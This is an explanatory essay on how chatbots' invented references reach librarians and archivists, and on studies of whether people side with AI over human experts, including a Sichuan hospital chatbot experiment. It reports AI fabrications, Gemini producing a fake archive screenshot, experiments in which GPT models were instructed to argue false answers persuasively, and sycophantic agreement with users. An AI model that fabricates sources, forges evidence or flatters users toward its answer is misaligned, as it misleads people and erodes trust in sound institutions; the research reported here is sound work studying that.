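# How confident AI fabrications turn into distrust of human expert institutions

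## Invented references and the institutions asked to find them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot sometimes invent books, journal articles and archive files and describe them as if they existed. People then ask libraries and archives for them, and the staff have to reply that there is nothing to fetch. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose archives researchers use heavily, published an *Important notice* on its website warning that chatbots may produce invented catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that never existed. Vergano's Scientific American report on the notice, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives two examples, the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The ICRC adds that a reference may lead nowhere because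 it is incomplete, because another institution holds the document, or because a chatbot made it up, and that a failed search "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information".

An archive has little reason to deny that it is hiding papers unless its staff expect somebody to suspect it. Someone who learns of a document from a chatbot and then hears from an archivist that it does not exist has to decide which to believe. Some people may believe the chatbot, and some of those may conclude that the archivist is lying. But the ICRC describes no case of this, and its notice is evidence only that the organisation thought the misunderstanding likely enough to be worth preventing.

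An *AI fabrication* here means a specific false claim that a model produces and presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Journalists and engineers usually call this "hallucination", a looser word that also covers vaguer errors. An *expert institution* is an organisation, such as a library, archive, hospital or news agency, that people rely on for knowledge they cannot check themselves, whether or not it deserves that reliance.

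### How a model produces a reference to nothing

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In use, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. References are easy to produce this way because their form hardly varies. When a user asks for an article on some subject, the model can supply the name of a scholar who works on it, then a title made of the field's usual words, a journal that prints such work, and a volume number that fits the year. Each element is probable given the ones before it. If the real reference appeared many times in the training text, the most probable sequence will usually be the true one. If it appeared rarely or never, the model still produces something that looks like a reference, without checking it against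 a catalogue.

AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, a guide for librarians who answer students' questions by online chat, includes the example of a patron who wanted the full text of "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework", an article Nikitah Okembe-RA Imani had supposedly written for the Journal of African American Studies in June 2009. The journal, volume and issue numbers are real, and Imani is a real scholar, but the article was never published.

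A well-formed citation used to be decent evidence that the cited work existed. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that a citation someone sent her led to a real item, however hard it was to get. Anyone who wrote out the volume and page numbers had normally seen the article or copied them from someone who had, but a language model can generate those numbers without doing either.

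Another problem with invented archival references is that they can easily match real ones. In *My 'methodology' was a series of errors*, published in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, the family historian Lyn James describes asking Gemini for the will of Francis Beaton, supposedly from 1652. She had already found the will of Richard Beaton, which mentioned a son called Francis. Gemini returned four reference numbers in the right series at the UK's National Archives, but all four led to the wills of other men. When James asked for an image of the search result, Gemini generated a fake screenshot of the archive's website with the wrong logo and "Archives" misspelt.

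### Where the ICRC overstates the problem

The ICRC wrote that chatbots do not conduct research or verify sources, "always produce an answer", and cannot indicate when no information exists. This describes a language model working from its training alone, but not current assistants in general. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that web search is now standard across the major providers. Some archives also have their own AI assistants. According to *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, these give users a short text with references to the archival sources used.

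Models don't always invent an answer; they can also decline to give one. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, recounts a January 2026 test in which the journalist Amanda Caswell asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to define an idiom she had just made up, about ketchup in a pocket and mustard up a sleeve. Only Claude refused. One question to three chatbots doesn't show how often they refuse. Models still often guess, in part because training tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

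AI systems that can search the web still invent references. Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems, all with some form of search, cited in answers to 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse as a group than models that ran a single search (10.7% against 4.8%), though most of that gap came from one Google agent, and OpenAI's did fairly well. The measure would also count a real page as invented if it had gone offline and the Wayback Machine had never copied it. The systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

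Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program for checking web addresses and let them revise their answers. The share of confirmed dead addresses fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Developers could therefore prevent much of the problem by having the assistant check its references before the user sees them. But a working address may lead to a page that does not support the claim, and a letter in an archive box described only in a printed inventory has no web address to check.

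Invented references have also been getting into the sources people use to check citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online research collections, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 non-existent references entered those papers in 2025 alone. Moderators at arXiv, one of the four collections, rejected a disproportionate share of the manuscripts that contained them, but most of the invented references got through. They then spread into citation databases, and Ojala notes that they turn up in Google Scholar, which librarians use to verify citations. So a student who doubts a librarian's word that an article does not exist isn't necessarily gullible, because the student may be able to produce a published paper that cites it.

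### What librarians and archivists report

The most specific figure on the scale of the problem comes from the Library of Virginia. Sarah Falls, the library's chief of researcher engagement, told Vergano that it estimates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email are now ChatGPT-generated. Only some of those emails contain invented citations, and the estimate does not measure how many patrons believe in a non-existent document or argue when a librarian corrects them. Falls also said that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record does not exist. A published book is normally listed in many catalogues, whereas an unpublished letter may exist in a single copy that one archive has described badly or not at all.

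Vergano's Scientific American article describes no patron accusing a librarian of anything. The accusation appears in Gizmodo's retelling, *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*, but that article gives no example of anyone accusing a librarian of hiding a book. The closest thing in it is a quotation of the ICRC's denial. Gizmodo also credits Falls with suggesting that people do not believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist, a remark that is not in the Scientific American article.

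Somewhat better evidence supports the weaker claim that some patrons trust a chatbot over a librarian. The Library Freedom Project, an American organisation that trains librarians in privacy and the critical use of technology, surveyed library workers in September and October 2025. While the survey was still running, its executive director, Alison Macrina, described early results to 404 Media, in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*. She said patrons were growing more trusting of their preferred AI tool, and that librarians reported some patrons becoming defensive about the accuracy of what it had recommended. The reporter summarised this more bluntly, writing that more people trust their chatbot than their librarian.

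Wilson (2026), in *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*, later presented preliminary findings from all 555 responses. Respondents said the effects on patrons included "unquestioning belief in AI summaries", hallucinated materials and a lower likelihood of asking librarians for help. Wilson does not report how many respondents named each effect. All the respondents were library workers. According to the invitation, which Guild (2025), in *LFP*, passed on to fellow academic librarians, the survey reflected the project's "skeptical approach toward AI adoption" and focused mostly on potential harms. The survey therefore documents how a self-selected and largely critical group of library workers sees its patrons. These workers deal with patrons every day and may well be right, but their answers cannot show how common the behaviour is.

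Patrons increasingly dismiss a library's chat service as AI, according to one of the survey's less noticed findings. Macrina likewise mentioned librarians whom patrons treat like robots. Even a patron who doesn't suspect a conspiracy has no particular reason to trust a librarian's answer over the one he already has if he thinks she is another chatbot.

First-hand accounts are mostly milder than the headlines. Schneider (2023), in *The Case of the Phantom Article*, recalls a researcher who asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article from the 1970s. Schneider and a colleague searched the journal itself, the JSTOR database, the global catalogue WorldCat, printed indexes and the endnotes of the author's other books. They traced the citation to a 300-word piece on a news aggregator website, which listed three scholarly sources, two of which did not exist. The style of the piece reminded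 Schneider of ChatGPT, and whoever posted it had not disclosed any use of AI. She observes on the Library of Virginia blog that readers who found the page would not have known to look out for invented sources. Such readers cannot prefer a chatbot's word to a librarian's, because they do not know that a chatbot is involved. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that patrons who ask him for non-existent books also do not know that AI is involved, and that requests rose after newspapers printed an AI-written reading list.

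McQuirter (2026), an archivist at the Hagley Museum and Library, reports in *AI for Archival Research?* a sharp rise in requests that researchers prepared with chatbots. He sees this partly as a gain, since the tools also lead people to real collections they might have missed. When an item turns out not to exist, the reaction he mentions is disappointment. In a post quoted by Futurism, a librarian describes searching unsuccessfully for three citations before asking the student where the list came from; the student admitted that it came from Google's AI summary. The AskAway guide comes closest to describing a dispute. It notes that some patrons believe someone with better search skills should be able to find the article, and that asking them directly whether ChatGPT supplied it can make them defensive.

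None of these librarians and archivists describes a patron accusing an institution of hiding something. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because people who write for a library's public blog have reasons to leave out their worst exchanges, and a patron who privately decides that the archive is lying may stop writing to it.

### Five steps from fabrication to distrust

The story behind the headlines runs together several events that can occur separately:

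1. A model produces a fabrication.
2. A person believes it.
3. An expert, or an expert institution, denies it.
4. The person settles on an explanation of the denial.
5. The person loses trust in the institution.

Each of these steps can fail to lead to the next. Gemini gave Lyn James a detailed fabrication, but she looked up every reference number in the National Archives' catalogue and kept questioning Gemini about its method until it produced a retraction, so no archivist had to correct her. Marcyk told WKAR that some patrons now come to the library with an answer they want to verify, and people who go to that trouble presumably have some doubts about it.

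Belief in an invented reference may also go unchallenged, because many people never ask a librarian and a librarian may need hours to check. Even then, the answer is often hedged. Marcyk says she cannot prove definitively that a reference is false, but she can tell a patron where a real article would appear and that she does not see it there. That honest answer leaves a determined patron some room to keep believing the reference is real.

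When a patron is told that an item does not exist, what happens next depends most on how the patron explains that answer. The patron may suspect that the item is being hidden, but may also accept that the chatbot made it up or suspect a garbled citation. Before chatbots, garbled citations were the usual reason a publication proved hard to find. Schneider once worked out that a request for "Chicago in Black and White" meant Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. Other patrons think that the librarian has not searched well enough, or that another archive has the file.

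Suspicion of a cover-up and distrust of the institution do not always occur together. A patron who thinks the staff are incompetent may lose trust in the library without suspecting anyone of hiding anything. Another may believe that an archive is keeping one sensitive file back, as archives sometimes do, and still rely on its catalogue for everything else. To find out which of these happens, someone would have to ask patrons about their trust in the institution before and after such an exchange, but the librarians' accounts cover only what happened at the reference desk.

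## How people weigh advice from AI against advice from other people

When a patron keeps asking for a book after hearing that it does not exist, librarians cannot tell how much he trusted the chatbot to begin with or what would have changed his mind. Psychologists can measure some of this by giving people advice of known accuracy, varying whether it comes from a machine or a person, and counting how often people take it.

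Findings on how people weigh AI advice against human advice seem to conflict, partly because studies use "trust" to mean different things. Some measure whether people like the advice, for instance whether they find it clear or well reasoned. Others measure how much people say they trust the adviser. Others measure *reliance*, which means acting on advice or adopting it as one's own answer. *Siding with the AI* is narrower than reliance: it means continuing to accept an AI's claim after a human expert has contradicted it, as a patron does who still believes the book exists. Few experiments measure this directly.

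Results on one measure may not hold for another. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a survey about imagined medical decisions, patients expressed the most trust in a doctor who decided alone but preferred a doctor who used a conventional risk calculator. A headline that people "trust" chatbots more than professionals could be based on any of these measures.

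### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on this question is older than chatbots. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants followed advice more closely when they believed an algorithm had produced it. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) note in *Objection Overruled!* that this held even when the subject was romantic attraction.

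Reviews of experiments since then suggest that people show both tendencies, depending heavily on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of research on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The researchers add that the resistance depends strongly on context, changes fast and is often an artefact of how it is studied. Another review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), gives a rule for predicting which people will prefer. As MIT Sloan summarises it, people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal tailoring. By that rule, a library patron who thinks a chatbot knows more than the librarian would probably prefer to ask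 the chatbot for a reference, because the right answer is the same whoever asks. People would probably prefer a human for advice about an illness or a pension.

Experimenters often measure reliance on advice by asking participants for an estimate, showing them some advice and then asking for a final estimate. If the final estimate is (1 − w) × the first estimate + w × the advice, then w is the weight the participant gave to the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Someone who first guesses 100, reads advice of 200 and ends at 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from an earlier experiment in which people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labeled "human" or "AI".

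When advice comes as numbers, people can compromise between sources. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When participants received recommendations from two AI systems at once, they gave some weight to each and kept about a third of the weight for their own first guess. When a chatbot tells a library patron that a book exists and a librarian says it doesn't, there is no midpoint to choose. Questions with one right and one wrong answer are closer to the patron's situation.

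### Following a model that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions of this kind in four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and made them hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Each participant answered all 30, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. After each conversation, the participant answered that question again.

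In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. The first two experiments also had a group for whom it was right twice. On the fifth question the model always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The instructions had warned all participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

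Even without persuasion, some people would change an answer they were unsure of. To allow for this, the researchers set a baseline switching rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this baseline, someone with no confidence would switch half the time by chance, and someone who was certain would never switch.

The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. "Feedback" means the screen displayed the correct answer after each conversation.

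| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
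| 4 | GPT-5, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant, conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, the 123 students felt especially unsure about the fifth question. Their average confidence was 21%, which puts the chance baseline at 40%. Feedback made a clear difference, but even after seeing the model get four questions wrong in a row, 61% of the students took its answer to the fifth. They relied on the model much more than their stated trust would suggest, since the same group later rated their likelihood of following this adviser in real life at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

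Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students but gave them no feedback. About nine in ten adopted the model's answer, whether the model had previously been right every time or wrong every time.

Experiment 3 was larger, with 420 students, and gave the model a harder task. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was below 3%. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer when the model had been right four times, but only 21% did when it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 38% gave it up when the model had been right and 48% when it had been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

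These students noticed some of the model's errors. On the four opening questions of Experiment 3, those without feedback adopted the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. But those who had resisted its false answers were no more wary of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A library patron could likewise correct a chatbot on a date he knows, then ask the library for a book the chatbot recommended.

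Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and that reliance fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to start out wary and to trust the model more as it proved helpful.

### What the conversation adds, and what people make of the errors

Half the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation with the model and saw only a single line, labeled "The LLM Assistant says:", that named an answer as correct. These hints persuaded 17% of them overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. A good track record made the hints more persuasive too, though again only with feedback. People can evidently learn whether a source tends to be right without any rapport with it, and the model's explanations then make it more persuasive whether or not its answer is true. Conversations in which the model flattered the participant were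 more likely to end in agreement, even when the researchers looked only at the model's opening message. Flattery may have helped persuade participants, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so this is only a correlation.

After the conversations, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. In Experiment 1, students whose adviser had been wrong every time rated both explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the adviser had in fact been instructed to mislead them. They knew for certain that it had been wrong but could not tell whether it was ignorant or dishonest. A patron who decides that an archivist is wrong must similarly choose between incompetence and concealment, probably with no better evidence, though Jones and colleagues did not test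 that case.

Their figures are far higher than those in most studies of AI persuasion, and the study design may have raised them. The participants had no money at stake and little reason to care about the questions. The first three samples were psychology undergraduates at one American university, and only those samples support the finding that a model's record makes no difference without feedback. Participants gave all their answers straight after the conversation, so the effect may fade.

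The model was also arguing for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, whereas a chatbot that invents a book has no instruction to defend it. Ordinary chatbots often back down when a user objects, as Gemini eventually did with Lyn James. When the models in these experiments abandoned their assigned answer, which happened in 4% of conversations, people who had initially disagreed with them were almost never persuaded. GPT-5, however, never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations.

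### Chatbots against ordinary people

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 American adults recruited online. Of these, 263 made decisions and the rest gave advice. Some decision-makers talked to GPT-5 and others to a fellow participant, and all received feedback. Over all five questions, decision-makers ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported what the decision-maker already thought. When the two disagreed on the first question, the gap was wider, at 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for human advisers.

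The human advisers were not experts. They had answered the same questions as the people they advised, and in about half their conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. Even when they were defending the true answer, human advisers told the participant something false in 35% of conversations, for example that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 did this in under 5%. That may be why a record of being right helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the humans, whose explanations could undo the credit they gained from the feedback. A physicist or a reference librarian would presumably explain a correct answer better, so the 18-point gap does not measure the gap between AI and experts.

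Studies of persuasion have tested AI against stronger human opponents. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found practically no average difference between messages written by AI and by people (g = 0.02, where g is a measure similar to d), though results varied widely across studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of whom had about eight hours of extra coaching, and found the AI more persuasive. But the experts in that study were experts in persuasion, whereas an archivist who says that a file does not exist relies on knowing the archive and may not be good at debate.

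In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with no correct answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice with a current ChatGPT model, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as the human advisers. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of adviser they would have.

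People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), and as more rational and convincing. They also rated it as more *sycophantic* (d = 0.63). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure its user at the expense of accuracy, but there was no accurate answer to compare the advice with, so the researchers could measure only agreement and reassurance. The transcripts were consistent with the ratings, since 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person meant to do, compared with 47% of the humans. The more sycophantic an adviser seemed, whether AI or human, the less manipulative people thought it was.

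Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be chance. When the advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Participants who followed those suggestions exactly would have given nearly the same in both groups, so the similar donations don't show that people admire AI advice and then ignore it. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it moved towards what each user already had in mind.

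The AI advisers also wrote far more than the human advisers, 525 words per conversation compared with 64.5, and gave reasons for their recommendations much more often. Some of the trust they attracted may have been a response to this effort. People paid a small fee to give advice in an online study have little incentive to explain it at length, and the same is true of a librarian with many emails to answer.

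### Chatbots against professionals

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults short pieces of written advice on personal finance. Participants rated expert advice higher than AI advice on 9 of 10 measures, including clarity of reasoning, trust and intention to rely on the advice. The differences were small to moderate (d between 0.20 and 0.47), and most remained when the advice carried no label.

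In this study, however, "expert advice" meant advice written in an expert's style. The researchers prepared each piece of advice in several versions with the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. One had the neutral, analytical tone of an AI assistant, another the structured, principle-based manner of a certified financial planner, and a third the chatty style of an online forum. This isolates the effect of style well, but it removes the advantages that GPT-5 had over lay advisers, such as knowing more and being able to answer objections. Participants received no advice from an actual planner and made no financial decisions. The study shows that people like the style expected of experts. A developer could train a chatbot to write that way, and Kapadia and colleagues suggest that this might narrow the gap.

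Two earlier studies used answers from real professionals. Schneiders and colleagues asked three lawyers and a version of ChatGPT to respond to 18 short questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Members of the public then rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9. Among 50 people who did not know who had written each answer, ChatGPT's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller gap in the same direction. Another 50 people, who saw who had written each answer, rated the two sources about equally.

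One of the questions came from someone whose father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer said the ticket presumably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about something else. Librarians do the same when they work out which book a garbled title refers to. But a reader who cannot check the answers may think that the lawyer is quibbling and that ChatGPT's answer is more helpful.

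In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions and doctors' replies from an online medical forum and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers into more and less accurate ones. Members of the public who did not know the source rated the accurate answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' replies (4.26 against 3.85 out of 5). They rated the inaccurate answers 4.06, which is not reliably different from the doctors' score, and said they would be about as likely to follow them as the doctors' replies. Today's models make fewer medical errors than GPT-3 did, so the study doesn't show how often people now get bad advice, but it is still good evidence that lay readers have trouble telling a fluent wrong answer from a sound one.

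The doctors had typed their replies quickly for a forum, and some contained spelling mistakes. Readers found GPT-3's answers easier to understand, although they were no longer than the doctors'. Clearer writing can therefore give an AI an advantage over an expert even when its answers are no longer, so length alone is a doubtful explanation for the results with lay advisers.

### When the AI has the advantage and when the expert does

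People give a chatbot's advice the most weight when they do not know who wrote it, have little confidence in their own answer and never learn whether the advice was right. Clear, full explanations add to that weight. People give an expert's advice more weight when they know that they are dealing with a professional, when the advice has to fit their own circumstances, and when they can see the AI's mistakes.

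Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written by either professionals or GPT-4, and sometimes switched the labels. People trusted GPT-4's text more, but they also trusted any text more when it was labeled as written by a human professional. This explains how people can prefer AI advice in blind comparisons and still say they would rather hear from a doctor. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites a growing body of research in which people prefer physicians' advice to AI advice and are more likely to follow it. One likely reason it gives is that people believe an algorithm will overlook what is particular to them. This fits Kapadia and colleagues' finding that, with the labels removed, the expert style had its largest lead (d = 0.60) on how well the advice suited the person's situation.

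A label saying that an adviser is human helps a librarian only if patrons believe it. In Maier and colleagues' study, 36% of the people who chatted with a human adviser did not believe the adviser was human, even though the researchers had told them it would be. Library workers report the same suspicion among patrons who use their chat services. When the public mistakes professionals for bots, they lose the benefit of being professionals and are still slower to type than a bot.

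Confidence makes people harder for an AI to persuade, especially when their first answer is correct. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that a model would win over 82% of people who had the correct answer but were only 50% sure of it, and 60% of those who were 90% sure. Confidence made less difference among people whose first answer was wrong. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Trained professionals may behave differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experienced radiologists are more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. But people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not know, and someone who asks for books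 on an unfamiliar subject has no confident belief about which ones exist.

Feedback had the strongest effect in these experiments, but it is also the hardest condition to reproduce in a library or a hospital. Jones and colleagues' participants read the correct answer on a screen and had no particular reason to doubt it. The researchers name this as a limitation, since feedback in ordinary life often comes from sources that people do not fully trust. When someone asks an archivist for a file that a chatbot invented, the archivist's reply is the feedback. The experiments suggest that people will rely less on the chatbot next time if they accept that reply as settling the matter. Someone who treats it as one more opinion is in much the same position as the students who received no feedback.

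None of these experiments showed people an AI and an expert openly disagreeing and recorded which one they believed, although a field experiment in a hospital has come closer.

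## When an AI contradicts a doctor or a news agency

In June 2025 a large public hospital in China's Sichuan Province began offering some outpatients, chosen at random by computer, a chatbot to consult before they saw the doctor. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 11,666 visits, about half of them by patients with access to the chatbot.

Patients at this hospital have few other sources of advice. They book directly with a specialist, without guidance from a family doctor, and the consultation lasts about nine minutes. One group received a link to the chatbot when they booked, on average a day before the appointment. Both groups saw the same doctors, so differences between doctors cannot explain the results.

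Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access to it, but offering it still changed what the doctors did. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the effects.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of access (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed any medicine | 87% | −4.6 | −5.8 to −3.4 |
| Doctor prescribed traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −3.6 to −0.8 |
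| Doctor prescribed antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −2.7 to −0.3 |
| Doctor ordered a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +1.1 to +4.3 |
| Patient "very satisfied" (survey) | 86% | −3.2 | −7.1 to +0.7 |
| Patient intends to comply fully (survey) | 87% | −4.1 | −7.8 to −0.4 |

If the link made no difference to the patients who ignored it, the whole change came from the 17% who used the chatbot. Prescriptions among them would then have fallen by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17). That is a large effect for a conversation that was usually one question and one reply.

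### Slanted advice is not false advice

Chen and colleagues also analysed the chatbot's conversations. The chatbot added a warning 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 91% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients usually had not asked about medicines or tests. Medicines came up in 59% of the chatbot's replies but in only 11% of the patients' messages.

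Antibiotics do have side effects, and a blood test would often help. The researchers call such advice *directional* because it leans one way even if each statement is correct. They attribute the lean to developers' fear of legal liability, since a developer risks more when its model recommends a drug than when it recommends a test that somebody else pays for. Six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaned the same way when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages. The models differed a good deal in how cautious they were about medicines, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the medical evidence.

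The researchers did not count the chatbot's false statements, so the experiment cannot show how patients respond to a fabrication. It also cannot show that patients were wrong to listen to the chatbot. Overprescription is well documented in China, and access to the chatbot reduced prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine and antibiotics most among doctors who had prescribed more of them than their colleagues. Some patients who questioned an antibiotic were probably right. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the patients were better off overall.

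The chatbot's advice seems to have worked largely through patients asking for something different and receptive doctors agreeing. Among doctors who told the researchers that medical knowledge patients pick up elsewhere is "very helpful", access to the chatbot cut prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. Among the other doctors, it cut prescribing by 3.5 points and hardly changed testing.

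After the visit, patients with access to the chatbot bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests as often as patients without it. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbot made them defy their doctors, but it isn't decisive, because a patient who persuaded the doctor not to prescribe an antibiotic would have no prescription to ignore.

The surveys are weak evidence for the opposite. Only 13% of patients answered, and those with access to the chatbot answered less often than those without (11% against 13.5%). The four-point gap in intended compliance could come from a small difference in who replied. Far more of the doctors answered their survey (171 of 179), and they did not know about the experiment while it ran. Doctors whose patients had access were 5.7 points less likely to call their patients very compliant, but with so few doctors, that gap amounts to about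 six people's answers.

### When the chatbot and the doctor disagree

Many people now consult both a doctor and a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 42% of American chatbot users in June 2026 used one to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider. In a late 2025 survey by West Health, an American health-care non-profit, 56% of adults who had recently used AI for health advice said one reason was that they liked to do their own research after seeing a doctor. Neither figure measures what people do when the two sources conflict.

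When researchers ask, people mostly say they would side with the doctor. For *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China who had used AI for advice about the disease. The participants valued chatbots for help preparing for appointments but treated the physician as the final authority. One said that if the two disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor." In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 people, 63% said they would most trust a complex diagnosis from a doctor relying only on their own expertise, while 8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviewed.

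These answers concern imagined conflicts, and people do not always predict their own behaviour well. The students who kept adopting GPT-4.5's wrong answers in the laboratory also said they would be unlikely to follow such an adviser in real life. Someone may sincerely say they would follow the doctor and then hesitate when the doctor recommends something unpleasant.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) comes closer to studying real conflicts. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms, and asked what happened when its advice differed from a doctor's. Most differences were minor, such as the choice of medicine, and people responded by asking questions or seeing another doctor. One patient with inflamed gums learned from a chatbot that irrigation might relieve the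 pain, but the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of extraction and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed.

Only one case involved a serious disagreement. A chatbot suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a further breast examination. Instead of simply believing the chatbot, the patient took its suggestion to a second doctor, who confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. No breast disease turned up. The patient trusted the first doctor less, but only after the second doctor had supported the chatbot's suggestion. The first doctor's caution may have been sensible, since ruling out breast disease is worthwhile even when something else is more likely.

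Many of the people Ding and Wang interviewed hid their use of AI, fearing that the doctor would take it as a sign of distrust. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient has consulted a chatbot can't know to address what it said. Patients at the Sichuan hospital were more open, and 81% of the survey respondents who had used the chatbot said they told their doctor. They probably found it easier to mention because the hospital had supplied it.

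Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people and found that those who thought more highly of AI's diagnoses trusted doctors more. They suggest that people gain confidence in a doctor when a chatbot agrees with the diagnosis or explains it in plainer language. But the survey measured everything at one time, so trusting people may simply trust both. Respondents rated doctors slightly above chatbots as sources of health information (3.82 versus 3.66 out of 5).

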